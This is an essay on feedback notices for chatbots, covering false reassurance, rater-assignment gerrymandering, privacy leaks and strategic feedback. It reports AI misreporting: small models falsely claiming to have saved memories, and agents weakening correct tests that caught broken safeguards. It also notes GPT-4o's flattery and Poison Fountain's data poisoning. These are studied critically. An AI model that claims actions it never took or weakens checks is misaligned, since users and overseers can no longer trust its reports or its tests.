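For accuracy, a user would gain most from information she gets before sending a correction. General statements such as "We train on ratings but not on comments" or "Staff read reports about medical errors" would help her decide where to put her effort. The company can make them without tracing anyone's correction.

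The MovieLens results suggest that group notices might encourage more corrections if they identify who benefited. A pharmacist might care more about the chatbot giving other pharmacists better warnings than about it having "improved for everyone". The effect could be weaker for a chatbot, because its users might have to wait months for the result, which nobody in the MovieLens studies had to do.

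Overseeing a chatbot is harder than overseeing a feed because researchers can copy a TikTok account, but they can't copy a company's chatbot and retrain it without a set of corrections. If the company published the test questions behind a group notice, outsiders could check the notice by asking the new version those questions, and the old version too if it was still available.

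## How a notice can give false reassurance

Suppose the pharmacist learns that the company used her correction to train the version released on 11 June. She might conclude that the chatbot now behaves differently, that it no longer makes the mistake about simvastatin, or that pharmacists like her have a say in how it answers. Each conclusion could be false even though the notice is true, and each could lead her to check or complain less than she should.

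### Believing that something changed

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) falsely told some participants that an AI system was learning from their feedback. All participants viewed three rounds of 30 images in which the system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand so that exactly 80 per cent of the results were right in every round. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. Within each group, some read that the system would update itself from their feedback between rounds, and had to wait 45 seconds for a fake update. The rest read that researchers would use their answers for quality control.

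The researchers analysed the answers of 107 people. Those who had read about updates tended to believe what they read, and on average rated their agreement with "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7. Yet they did not trust the system significantly more than the others did, or think it significantly more accurate. Both groups thought the system became less accurate between the first round and the third.

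This suggests that a false notice does not make people trust a system whose errors they can see. But the belief was weak. The midpoint of the scale is 4, and the answers varied enough that many people must have been neutral or sceptical. A study of this size could also miss a small effect. According to the paper's abstract, correcting the boxes lowered people's trust, but the difference was not significant in this experiment. People who redrew boxes did judge the system's change over time more harshly.

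In two further experiments, 144 crowdworkers and 94 computer science students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The program was again 80 per cent accurate throughout, but this time people thought it was improving. Differences between rounds accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in the crowdworkers' accuracy estimates and 4.5 per cent in the students'. The crowdworkers' estimates rose more, perhaps partly because they had all seen the passages in the same order.

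One group in each text experiment gave no corrections and heard nothing about updates, yet perceived just as much improvement, so the notice did not create that impression. The result is still worrying because a user's own experience may seem to confirm a false notice. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people gradually came to agree with the program's reasoning as they read the words it chose. A chatbot that explains its answers might have a similar effect.

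These sessions lasted between 11 and 24 minutes on average, and nobody found out during the task that the updates were fake. Honeycutt and colleagues review older studies of human teams, in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their views, but less if the leader asked for those views and then ignored them. A company caught sending false notices might lose trust in the same way.

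Mozilla used a placebo control, a button that did nothing, as a comparison in its YouTube audit. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not do what they expected, users often blamed themselves.

A larger study, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had a fake one that only shuffled them. The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier slider may have been useful even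 when fake, because it let people see more than the ten posts they started with.

Only 28 per cent of people given a fake slider used it, and any gain in satisfaction was limited to people who used a slider. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. In other research, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

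These studies give little reason to fear that a feedback button or a thank-you message will make users much happier with a bad product. They provide less evidence about specific false beliefs. The pharmacist may wrongly believe that the chatbot has stored her warning, even if her overall opinion of it hasn't improved.

### Promises from the chatbot itself

The chatbot itself may give the false notice. If it answers a correction with "Thank you, I'll remember that", the promise could refer to the current conversation, a stored note or the shared model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) traces the belief that chatbots learn from people's chats to confusion between these three.

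Claude once told the blogger Tim Boucher, "I will keep using such critiques and feedback to guide my development." Boucher says he asked Anthropic, which explained that Claude was only adapting within that conversation. This is one anecdote, but a benchmark now gives some idea of how common such promises are.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave chatbots 293 requests for something to happen later, such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time." Four small open models had no tools to carry these out and had not been told what would persist after the conversation. They promised something they could not do, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9 per cent of their responses overall and in 82 per cent of their responses to requests to remember something. The researchers wrote almost all of the memory requests themselves, because people in public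 chat logs seldom make them.

The automatic checker was sometimes too harsh. When Tang and colleagues counted every disagreement with human reviewers in the chatbots' favour, the overall failure rate was still at least 31.5 per cent. Even when the models had a working memory tool, 10.4 per cent of responses said a preference had been saved when the model had saved nothing.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, did far better. It failed in 4.4 per cent of responses without tools and never claimed to have done something it had not. It also judged the responses, including its own, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Users of the leading chatbots probably get fewer empty promises than users of customer-service bots that run on small models.

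Developers can also tell a chatbot what to say. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's published instructions in May 2025 directed Claude to tell unhappy users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation" and to point them to the thumbs-down button. By September 2025, the instructions on Anthropic's *System Prompts* page still mentioned the button but no longer included the disclaimer. The April 2026 instructions in *System Prompts* (2026) require Claude Opus 4.7 to look for a memory tool before saying it has no memory.

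The old disclaimer would now often be false, because Claude has a memory and Anthropic may train on the chats of consumers who allow it. But deleting it removed the one warning to users not to expect the chatbot to learn as they talked. Anthropic may have put a replacement elsewhere. Willison reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the published instructions are incomplete and that, according to Claude, the missing parts include the notes on memory.

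### Believing that the problem is fixed

Now suppose the June version really has changed, and warns anyone who asks whether a patient on simvastatin can start clarithromycin. A nurse asks about the same two drugs by their brand names, whether a patient on Zocor can take Biaxin, and the chatbot says yes. A company that had tested only the pharmacist's original question would have said in its notice, in good faith, that the chatbot "now warns people" about the combination.

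A correction may or may not carry over to other wordings. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that small changes to a task can change a model's answer. It asked models whether they could do various tasks, then altered the tasks slightly. Every model changed its judgment in more than 45 per cent of cases. The models were judging their own abilities, and nobody had corrected them beforehand, so the company can't use this figure to estimate how often the pharmacist's correction would fail. But the result does show why one right answer is weak evidence that a model will answer a similar question correctly.

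A model can also apply a correction too broadly. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, but its relative azithromycin hardly does. A model that learned to warn about taking antibiotics with simvastatin might frighten patients away from azithromycin, a reasonable alternative, though the pharmacist would see only that it now answered her question correctly.

Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found this kind of spread in the memories of six leading models. Notes from conversations in which users had described being harmed by uncritical feedback made the models too harsh about later mathematical work, arguments and poems. Notes from conversations in which users had sought emotional support pushed the models towards flattery. In programming, notes about repairing outdated tests led agents to weaken correct tests that caught broken safeguards. The models wrote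 some notes too generally and applied others too widely.

Even if a user can read and confirm a memory note, she may not be able to tell from it how the system will behave. For example, the notice "We will remember that you want more critical feedback" would be true even if the system were about to review her poems unfairly. The experiments concerned memory rather than the shared model, but Composer had a similar problem when it learned from complaints about bad edits to avoid editing.

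### Believing that being counted means having influence

A company could invite 27 people to help decide how cautious its chatbot should be by comparing three possible answers, two at a time. For each of the three pairs, 15 of the 27 would prefer the more cautious answer and 12 the less cautious one. Each person has time to judge only one pair, so nine people judge each.

The result can depend on who judges which pair. A theorem in *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) implies that, for some sets of preferences among the 27 people, one assignment gives a vote of 7 to 2 for the more cautious answer and another gives 6 to 3 against it. With such preferences, whoever makes the assignment can choose the winner of each pair separately, even though everyone votes once and honestly and each pair gets nine votes. A notice that reads "We counted your vote, and everyone had an equal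 number" would be true whichever side won.

The theorem describes a specially constructed group. To arrange the result with certainty, an organiser would need to know how everyone will vote, but in practice would have to predict this from past votes. Someone who is strict about everything doesn't help the organiser, because she judges the same number of answers wherever she is assigned. The organiser gains from people whose strictness depends on the topic, such as someone who often calls medical answers unsafe but seldom objects to political ones. Assigning her to the medical answers, and someone with the opposite habits to the political ones, produces more "unsafe" votes on both.

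Liu and colleagues tested this with existing data in which people had judged whether a chatbot's responses were safe. A program used each person's past judgments to assign people to responses in the way expected to produce the most "unsafe" votes. It had no access to the new votes, could not change how many each person cast, and had to keep the required demographic mix. The researchers then trained a small language model on the resulting votes and measured what share of new responses it flagged as unsafe. They compared that share with the results from models trained on six assignments that ignored people's past judgments.

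| Data | People | Judgments per person | Change in share flagged, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, 144 responses | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, 432 responses | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point shift may be exceptional, since another split of the same dataset gave only 5 points. The interval in the last row includes zero, and an earlier comparison with two other neutral assignments gave −5.5 points. There is good evidence that the method can work, but it is unclear how large its effect would usually be.

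The program's influence depended on how many past judgments it could link to each person. On the first split, its assignments raised the share flagged by 49 percentage points more with 100 judgments per person than with only ten. In the first comparisons on the larger dataset, the steered models were also worse at ranking unsafe responses above safe ones.

This was a simulation, and the paper gives no example of a company doing it. Companies also have good reasons to use people's histories, for instance to send questions about drugs to pharmacists. But choosing whom to ask also determines whose standards the model learns. On a product with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users choose what to rate, but the company still decides who gets a pop-up asking for a rating and whose comments staff read. A use notice tells the pharmacist that her judgment was used, but she would also need to know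 about those decisions to tell how much say she had.

### What wording, fresh tests and audits can do

A company could reply that all of these faults come from careless notices, and that careful wording, better testing and outside checks would fix them. This reply is strongest for false claims that something changed. The company can add to a receipt notice, "The chatbot has not changed yet, and we may not use your correction." If the product shows "saved to memory" only after its software has written the note, the message no longer depends on the chatbot's own account of what it did. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), users have been able since August 2026 to see, edit and delete everything Claude remembers, so they can check such a message themselves.

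Tang and colleagues tried three ways to stop chatbots making promises they can't keep. Telling small models what would persist after the conversation cut failures from 45.9 to 25 per cent when the models had no tools. Ordering them not to promise anything without using the right tool cut failures to about 5 per cent, but models with a scheduling tool refused more requests they could have carried out. Having a second program check each reply, and the chatbot rewrite it when needed, cut failures to about 3 per cent with fewer needless refusals. None of the three reliably made a model use a tool it had, so a rewritten reply may admit that the chatbot saved nothing when the user wanted a note saved.

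O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, recommend explaining what a chatbot can do outside the conversation. They examined 11,429 programming chats from 2023 and 2024 and found 450 in which users seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked, such as remembering earlier sessions. The chatbot refused outright in only a minority of these 450 chats, and least often where the result was easiest to fake.

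But an accurate notice can still leave readers with false beliefs. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which beginners assumed that a model's code was correct even after hearing that it might contain bugs. A company should therefore test its notices on readers. Hsu and colleagues suggest that auditors ask people how a control works and compare their answers with the truth. A company could do the same with a notice by showing it to fifty users and asking what changed, for whom, and whether they would still check an answer about simvastatin.

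The main protection against announcing a fix too early is testing the chatbot on questions that are new to the model. These should include brand names, related drugs and combinations that need no warning. If the chatbot gets 20 randomly chosen questions right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, it would have to get about 300 right in a row. That much testing is reasonable for a dangerous error, and the company can reuse the questions for later versions if it keeps them out of the training data.

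The notice should also report the failures. "It gave the right warning in 94 per cent of our tests" sounds as if the problem is fixed, even though about one answer in 17 was still wrong. A pharmacist who reads "it still missed the warning in 6 of every 100 tests, so please keep checking" is less likely to stop checking. Even then, testers can miss a problem they did not think to look for, as OpenAI did with flattery in GPT-4o.

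Wording and tests are least effective against the belief that being counted means having influence. An auditor who checked only how many judgments each person gave would approve every assignment in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that audits also record the rules for assigning people and the information available to whoever assigns them.

The researchers also tested a rule that limits the organiser's freedom over assignments. In a separate experiment, 48 people had rated hazards in videos. The researchers trained one model on assignments meant to raise the ratings and another on assignments meant to lower them, and the two models' scores differed by 7 points out of 100. When a public rule that ignored past ratings fixed half the assignments, the gap fell to 2.8 points without losing any ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set mix of topics narrowed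 the gap for videos, but not clearly for chatbot responses.

Fixing assignments in advance therefore reduces the organiser's influence without removing it, and may make it harder to send drug questions to pharmacists. Outsiders can't check whether assignments were fixed by using the chatbot, because the evidence is in the company's assignment records. If the company won't let an auditor see those records, it can still tell a rater that it used her judgment, but it should not tell her that she helped decide how the chatbot answers.

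## What a notice can reveal about the user and about others

To tell the pharmacist in June what her correction of 3 March did, the company has to keep a record linking her to it until then. Privacy practice favours removing that link early, so that anyone who later steals, leaks or demands the data can't tell who wrote what. The pharmacist may not mind people knowing that she corrected an answer about simvastatin, but someone who corrects an answer about HIV drugs or bankruptcy may mind a great deal. The pharmacist's message could also contain details about her patient, who never agreed to share them.

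Before Anthropic uses feedback, it removes the link to the user who gave it. By the time a correction has changed a model, the company therefore no longer knows whom to tell.

### What the companies keep

Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, let a rating override a user's decision to opt out of training. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company "will" train on material that a user gives feedback about, whatever her settings, though its help page uses "may" instead. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), switching off the "Keep activity" setting keeps a user's future chats out of training unless she sends feedback.

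| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini, with "Keep activity" off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company takes with the feedback | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, but not raw files from connected services such as Google Drive | Context including the last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps |
| How long it keeps this | Not stated on its help page | Up to five years | Up to three years after review |
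| What it does about identity | Takes "steps to reduce" personal information in training data | Removes the user ID before use, and does not combine feedback with the user's other chats | Disconnects reviewed feedback from the account |

The 24-hour window could surprise people. If the pharmacist used Gemini and had asked it about her own sick leave that morning, her afternoon complaint about simvastatin could include the morning's chat.

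Cutting the link between a user and her correction protects her from people who read the data later, but it also reduces her control. When a Gemini user deletes her activity, Google does not delete chats that reviewers have already seen, because it has disconnected them from her account. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days but keeps feedback for five years. A user may also lose her legal right to see a correction once it is no longer linked to her.

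Anthropic does not train on chats from business accounts by default, but a thumbs-down can allow it to train on the conversation being rated. The account's owner can switch the rating buttons off. A hospital might do so to stop staff from sending patients' details to Anthropic with one click, but it would then send no corrections either.

The notice can also reach the wrong reader. An email that begins "Thank you for correcting our answer about HIV treatment" may appear on a tablet that a whole family uses. If someone signs up with her work email address, her employer's administrator may be able to see what is in her Anthropic account. A safer email would say only that there is news about a correction and leave the details for her to read after she logs in, though this would not hide them from the administrator.

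### What public changes gave away

Publishing only totals may not avoid these problems, because totals can expose individuals when they change over time. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed this for websites that recommend items on the pattern of "customers who bought this item also bought". The researchers already knew some of what a person had bought, read or answered, for example from public reviews. By watching the public recommendations change, they could infer other things the person had done.

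Researchers spent four months following three very active members of LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books. They could make 58 inferences per member with half of them right, or six with 90 per cent right. On Hunch, a site that asked its users personal questions, five volunteers each gave five answers that the researchers did not know. At the most cautious setting, the researchers inferred a third of these answers and made no mistakes.

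The inferences from changes were based on more than what similar people do. In a test with simulated Hunch users, they were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a standard prediction from other people's answers.

The researchers couldn't measure how accurate their inferences were on Amazon because it keeps purchases private, but a few customers later confirmed an inference by reviewing the item. One of them openly reviewed a gay-themed film within a month, but another buyer might have wanted to keep the purchase secret.

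These were small tests on active users, and some of the sites have since changed or closed. A larger simulation used film ratings from 10,000 Netflix users. At 90 per cent accuracy, the method found only 4.5 per cent of the ratings that the most active users had made in a month. Ratings of obscure films were the most exposed, because one person's rating changes the recommendations for a rarely watched film much more than those for a popular one.

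The same would be true of notices about corrections. Suppose a company publishes a monthly count of the reports it trained on for each pair of drugs, and the count for a rare pair goes from zero to one. A colleague who heard the pharmacist complain about that pair now knows that she reported it and that the company used her report. A single correction also has the most measurable effect on rare topics, so the company would find it hardest to hide the identities of the users it could most truthfully notify about their individual effect.

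### What an explanation gives away about other people

Some explanations of a model's behaviour name the training examples that influenced it most. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested how often such explanations expose whose records are in the training data. For each record in a training set, they asked for the five records that most influenced the model's decision about it. If the record itself was on the list, the explanation proved that the record was in the training set.

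| Training data | Records exposed by a list of five | Records exposed by a list of one |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 63% | 33% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 24% | 16% |
| Adults' incomes | 21% | 10% |

Unusual records were often at greater risk. Children under ten made up 0.2 per cent of the hospital data, and lists of five exposed all of them. In the income data, the lists exposed 40 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people, compared with 21 per cent of people overall. But being in a minority did not always raise the risk. The lists exposed only 1 per cent of people under 20 in the income data, probably because nearly all of them had low incomes and the model could classify them without relying on any one record.

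Each model was simple and was trained on about 2,000 records or fewer, so the percentages can't be applied to a chatbot. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the share of people exposed fell slowly, but the number exposed rose.

A notice about the effect of one user's feedback can reveal other users' feedback, even if it doesn't include their messages. Suppose the pharmacist votes for one of two answers about simvastatin and receives the notice, "Your vote raised the predicted share of people who prefer this answer from 60 to 63.6 per cent." In the simple reward model with one number, she can work out that ten other people voted, six for her answer and four against it, because 7 out of 11 is 63.6 per cent. If the voters were the eleven pharmacists at her hospital and she knows how nine of her colleagues voted, she can also work out how the tenth did.

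A real reward model would not give such an exact result, but the effect of one correction always depends on the corrections everyone else sent. Even a kind message such as "only one other person noticed this error" gives the user information about that person.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model or to extract private data. They found no type of explanation that was always unsafe and no defence that always worked. In several studies, the attacker used a shared or stolen explanation that the system had produced for someone else. A company should therefore protect its notices the way it protects the corrections, and warn users before they post a notice online.

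Withholding every notice would not remove the risk either. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who build their own explanations from a model's ordinary answers. They recommend measuring how much more an attacker can learn with an explanation than without one. By that measure, a notice that "the chatbot now warns about this combination" adds little, since anyone can ask the chatbot, but a count of the people who reported the error reveals something nobody outside the company could otherwise see.

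### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that only one contains the pharmacist's data, and a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. The procedure satisfies a limit of ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

P(output in *S* with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(output in *S* without her data)

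and if the same is true with the two datasets swapped. Many practical systems use a looser version, which adds a tiny constant to the right-hand side.

When the limit ε is 0.1, e^ε is 1.105, so an output that had a 10 per cent chance without her data has at most an 11.05 per cent chance with them. When the limit is 1, e^ε is 2.718 and the chance can rise to about 27 per cent. If her data were initially as likely to have been used as not, the limit also caps how well anyone can guess from the output whether they were used.

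| Limit ε | A 10% chance can rise to at most | Guesses about her data that can be right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.05% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 74% | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% |

Differentially private training usually limits how much each person's data can change the model's weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. Removing names and account numbers does not limit that influence, and the model may still repeat the text of a correction.

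The company also has to decide what to count as one person's data. Many systems protect each example separately. If the pharmacist sends twenty corrections, each protected with a limit of 0.1, the limits add up to 2, and a 10 per cent chance can rise to 74 per cent. To protect her as a person, the company has to limit the combined effect of all twenty.

To do that, the company has to know which twenty corrections came from the same user. If it strips every identifier from its feedback, which is a common privacy measure, it can't apply this stronger one. Giving all twenty corrections the same random code would be enough, without her name. Even then, the limit would not fully protect her patient if a doctor and a nurse had also described his case in their own messages.

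### Why strong privacy leaves little to report

Differential privacy limits the difference one person's correction can make, and an individual notice is informative only if that difference is noticeable. For example, the chatbot might warn about the drugs in 91 per cent of tests without the pharmacist's correction and in 93 per cent with it. Training with a limit of 0.1 rules out that result as an average over training runs. Without her correction, the chatbot fails to warn in 9 per cent of tests, and with it that share can't fall below 9 ÷ 1.105, or 8.1 per cent. Her correction could therefore raise the warning rate by at most 0.9 percentage points, and would probably raise it by far less.

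The truthful individual notice would then be "your correction alone changed almost nothing". The company could send it to everyone without calculating anything, since it follows from how the company trains and not from what any user wrote. But readers might wrongly conclude that corrections are pointless. If forty pharmacists each have a limit of 0.1, their limits add up to 4, which would allow their reports together to cut missed warnings from 9 per cent to below 0.2 per cent. The actual drop may be smaller, but a notice saying that the group made a difference could easily be true. A better message would be, "We limit how far any one person's feedback can change the chatbot, but reports from many people can change it a lot."

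To tell a user more, a company would have to calculate the effect of her corrections from the data, for instance with influence functions. The result also depends on other people's corrections, so giving it to her releases more information about them and counts towards their privacy limits. Suppose a company trains with a limit of 1 per person and then sends twelve sets of notices a year, each with a limit of 0.1. At worst, the total after a year is 2.2. An output that had a 10 per cent chance without someone's data could then have up to a 90 per cent chance with it, compared with up to 27 per cent from training alone.

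Some notices add nothing to the total. If the company trains a model under the limit and then scores it on test questions that its own staff wrote, it can publish the score freely. The score comes from the model alone, so the limit on the model already covers it.

### What each protection costs

The simplest protection is a minimum group size. Google uses one for location data. Before it stores where a Gemini user was, it widens the place to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. If a company applied the same minimum to notices, the forty pharmacists who reported clarithromycin with simvastatin would get no notice about that pair. They might instead get one about 3,000 reports of drug interactions in general, and they could not tell from it whether the error they reported was gone.

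People with rare conditions would usually fall below the minimum. Shokri and colleagues warn of the same dilemma with explanations, where minorities may have to accept either more exposure or lower quality.

A minimum group size can also fail when the company publishes often. If it reports 1,000 people one week and 1,001 the next, both groups are large enough, but the difference is one person. Publishing on fixed dates and holding back small changes helps. Calandrino and colleagues suggest updating rare items only several times a year. One site in their study, the music service Last.fm, changed its lists once in about four months, and for one listener only 557 of 2,612 inferences were right. Other features of Last.fm also made inference harder, so the delay doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. The researchers note that infrequent updates can hide sudden, important changes. For a dangerous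 error about medicines, a delay of several months may do more harm than the leak it prevents.

Unlike a minimum group size, random noise protects people without excluding small groups, but it can still make those groups' figures useless. If each person counts once, the standard method for publishing a count adds a random number that lies within 3 ÷ ε of zero 95 per cent of the time. With a limit (ε) of 0.1, that is 30 in either direction. The published figure for the forty pharmacists would usually fall between 10 and 70, while the figure for 3,000 people would usually be off by at most 1 per cent. With a limit of 1, the figure for the pharmacists would usually fall between 37 and 43, but each of them would have much weaker protection.

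The third approach is to keep the link on the user's own device. The pharmacist's phone can create and store a random code, and the company files her correction under that code. After the June release, the company publishes a list of codes and their outcomes, such as "discarded" or "used in training". Her phone downloads the whole list and looks for her code, so the company never learns who checked. A list of a million codes would take about 16 megabytes.

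This does not reduce accuracy and works well for a use notice. But the company cannot reach her if it later finds that her correction was dangerous. An individual notice would still require the company to store her correction separately and calculate its effect, with the same risk to the other people in the data.

A company could also let users choose whether to be told. A box beside the comment field might read, "Tell me what happens to this correction. We will keep your address with it until the next version comes out, then delete the address." Users who tick the box accept a known risk until then, and the company can immediately unlink everyone else's corrections from their addresses. But the pharmacist can accept that risk only for herself, not for her patient. If her message names him, the company should remove his details before it stores either the message or her address.

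## Gaming the feedback once its effects are known

When the pharmacist learns that the company trains on her ratings, she may start to rate differently. If she checks the drug leaflet before pressing thumbs-down, her corrections become more accurate, and the change is harmless. But she might also mark down every answer that lacks a warning, even those she finds acceptable, because she wants more caution than other users do. This is strategic exaggeration, in which someone overstates a real opinion to gain influence. Organised manipulation doesn't have to involve a real opinion. A marketing agency might open 200 accounts and vote for any answer that recommends a client's drug.

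### What people do when they know what counts

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether people behave differently once they know what information an algorithm uses. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

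The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest read nothing new. The player actually chose every song at random, so only the messages differed.

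People who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80 per cent more than the 6.4 rated by people who had read about listening time. Compared with people given no new information, reading about likes raised the number of ratings by 2.9, while reading about listening time lowered it by 3.0. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than people who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

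The message about listening time did not mention likes, so the people who gave fewer likes were not simply following instructions. But neither message had a significantly larger effect on people who expected recommendations, even though only they had anything to gain. Habit may explain part of the result.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47 per cent described doing so deliberately, 28 per cent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times, and the 47 per cent is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

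Some of these people were trying to help the system. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Several others tried to hide from it by using private browsing, and one clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed so that YouTube could not "pigeonhole" them.

A false thumbs-up on a music service mainly affects the feed of the person who gave it, but in a shared model it may affect everyone. If a user presses thumbs-down on a correct answer about simvastatin because she wants shorter answers, the reward model may learn to score the content lower.

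A company that doesn't explain how it uses feedback still gets strategic feedback, but from people who are guessing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but the participants who read nothing new also seem to have acted on a theory of how their ratings would be used. They rated more songs than the people who had read about listening time, presumably because they assumed that likes count on services such as Spotify.

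A notice can also change honest feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about what an AI system could do changed which of its behaviours they preferred. A company that starts sending notices should therefore record which raters have seen them. Otherwise it may mistake a change in how people rate for a change in the chatbot's quality.

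### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Whether users gain by exaggerating depends on how the company combines their feedback. Suppose it averages five users' scores, from 0 to 10, for how cautious the chatbot should be about medicines. Their honest scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, which average 4.4. The pharmacist, who wants 8, can raise the average to 4.8 by saying 10. If the user who wants 2 then says 0, the average returns to 4.4, but two of the five scores are now false.

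If the company uses the median, the middle score, the result is 4 whether the pharmacist says 8 or 10. Any score below 4 would move the median down, away from what she wants. So she can't gain by lying, even if she knows the rule and everyone else's score. But she also can't show how much is at stake. The median is still 4 even if patients get hurt at any setting below 8.

Chatbot users usually choose between answers instead of giving a number, but they can still exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. Suppose the pharmacist cares only about warnings and a patient cares only about plain language. Answer A is fairly good at both. Answer B has better warnings but is hard to read. The company learns each person's tastes from many such choices and picks the answer with the higher total value.

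| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the pharmacist | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the patient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the pharmacist pretends to get | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The pharmacist doesn't mind plain language, but if she votes as though she disliked it, the company picks B. She gains 0.25 and the patient loses 0.5.

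A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost worthless to the group.

They also prove that with *k* raters, the total benefit from any strategyproof method can be as low as 1/*k* of the best possible total, however much data the company collects. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting: a rule that nobody can game must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, the first kind of rule can choose something the other nine dislike, and the second can choose something all ten dislike.

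To avoid this drawback, the researchers add the assumption that the company can adjust each trait of the model independently. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each trait, and allows for estimation errors by planning for the worst plausible case. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on her gain halves when everyone supplies four times as many ratings. The result also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

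The assumption is strong for chatbots. When OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked, GPT-4o seems to have become more flattering as well, so its traits were probably linked. The method also needs many ratings from each person, and the company has to know which ratings came from the same person.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to remove the gain from exaggeration. For each question, the company counts which answer each person prefers and ignores how strongly they prefer it. The pharmacist would vote for B and the patient for A, so the model might give each answer half the time. Pretending to dislike plain language no longer helps the pharmacist, because she was already voting for B. The average total is 0.875, a little less than the total of 1 if the model always gave A.

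The researchers calculated this loss for four sets of real choices, including one in which 2,387 people chose between chatbot answers, and found it limited in all four, although in theory it has no limit. The worst cases arise when a few people care a great deal and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Drug warnings could be such a case if most users slightly prefer shorter answers.

Under this rule, honest voting is the best choice even for someone who knows how the company counts votes, so the company could publish the rule without encouraging anyone to lie. However, the proof assumes that people's preferences depend on a fixed set of features of the answers. If training changes how the model represents those features, as ordinary chatbot training does, the guarantee is only approximate.

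Companies could also pay people to give honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful opinions even when nobody can check them, for example by rewarding people whose answers agree. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments would suit hired raters better than a pharmacist who presses thumbs-down during a shift.

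None of these proofs covers a person who votes several times under different names. If the pharmacist opens four more accounts and scores 8 from all five, the nine scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and five 8s, so the median is 8, the result she wants.

### What coordinated votes can do to a shared model

Some people want to damage AI models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities hostile to AI, discusses Poison Fountain, a project that offers misleading text to the programs that collect training data. This example doesn't show whether someone could do similar damage with only an ordinary account and a feedback button.

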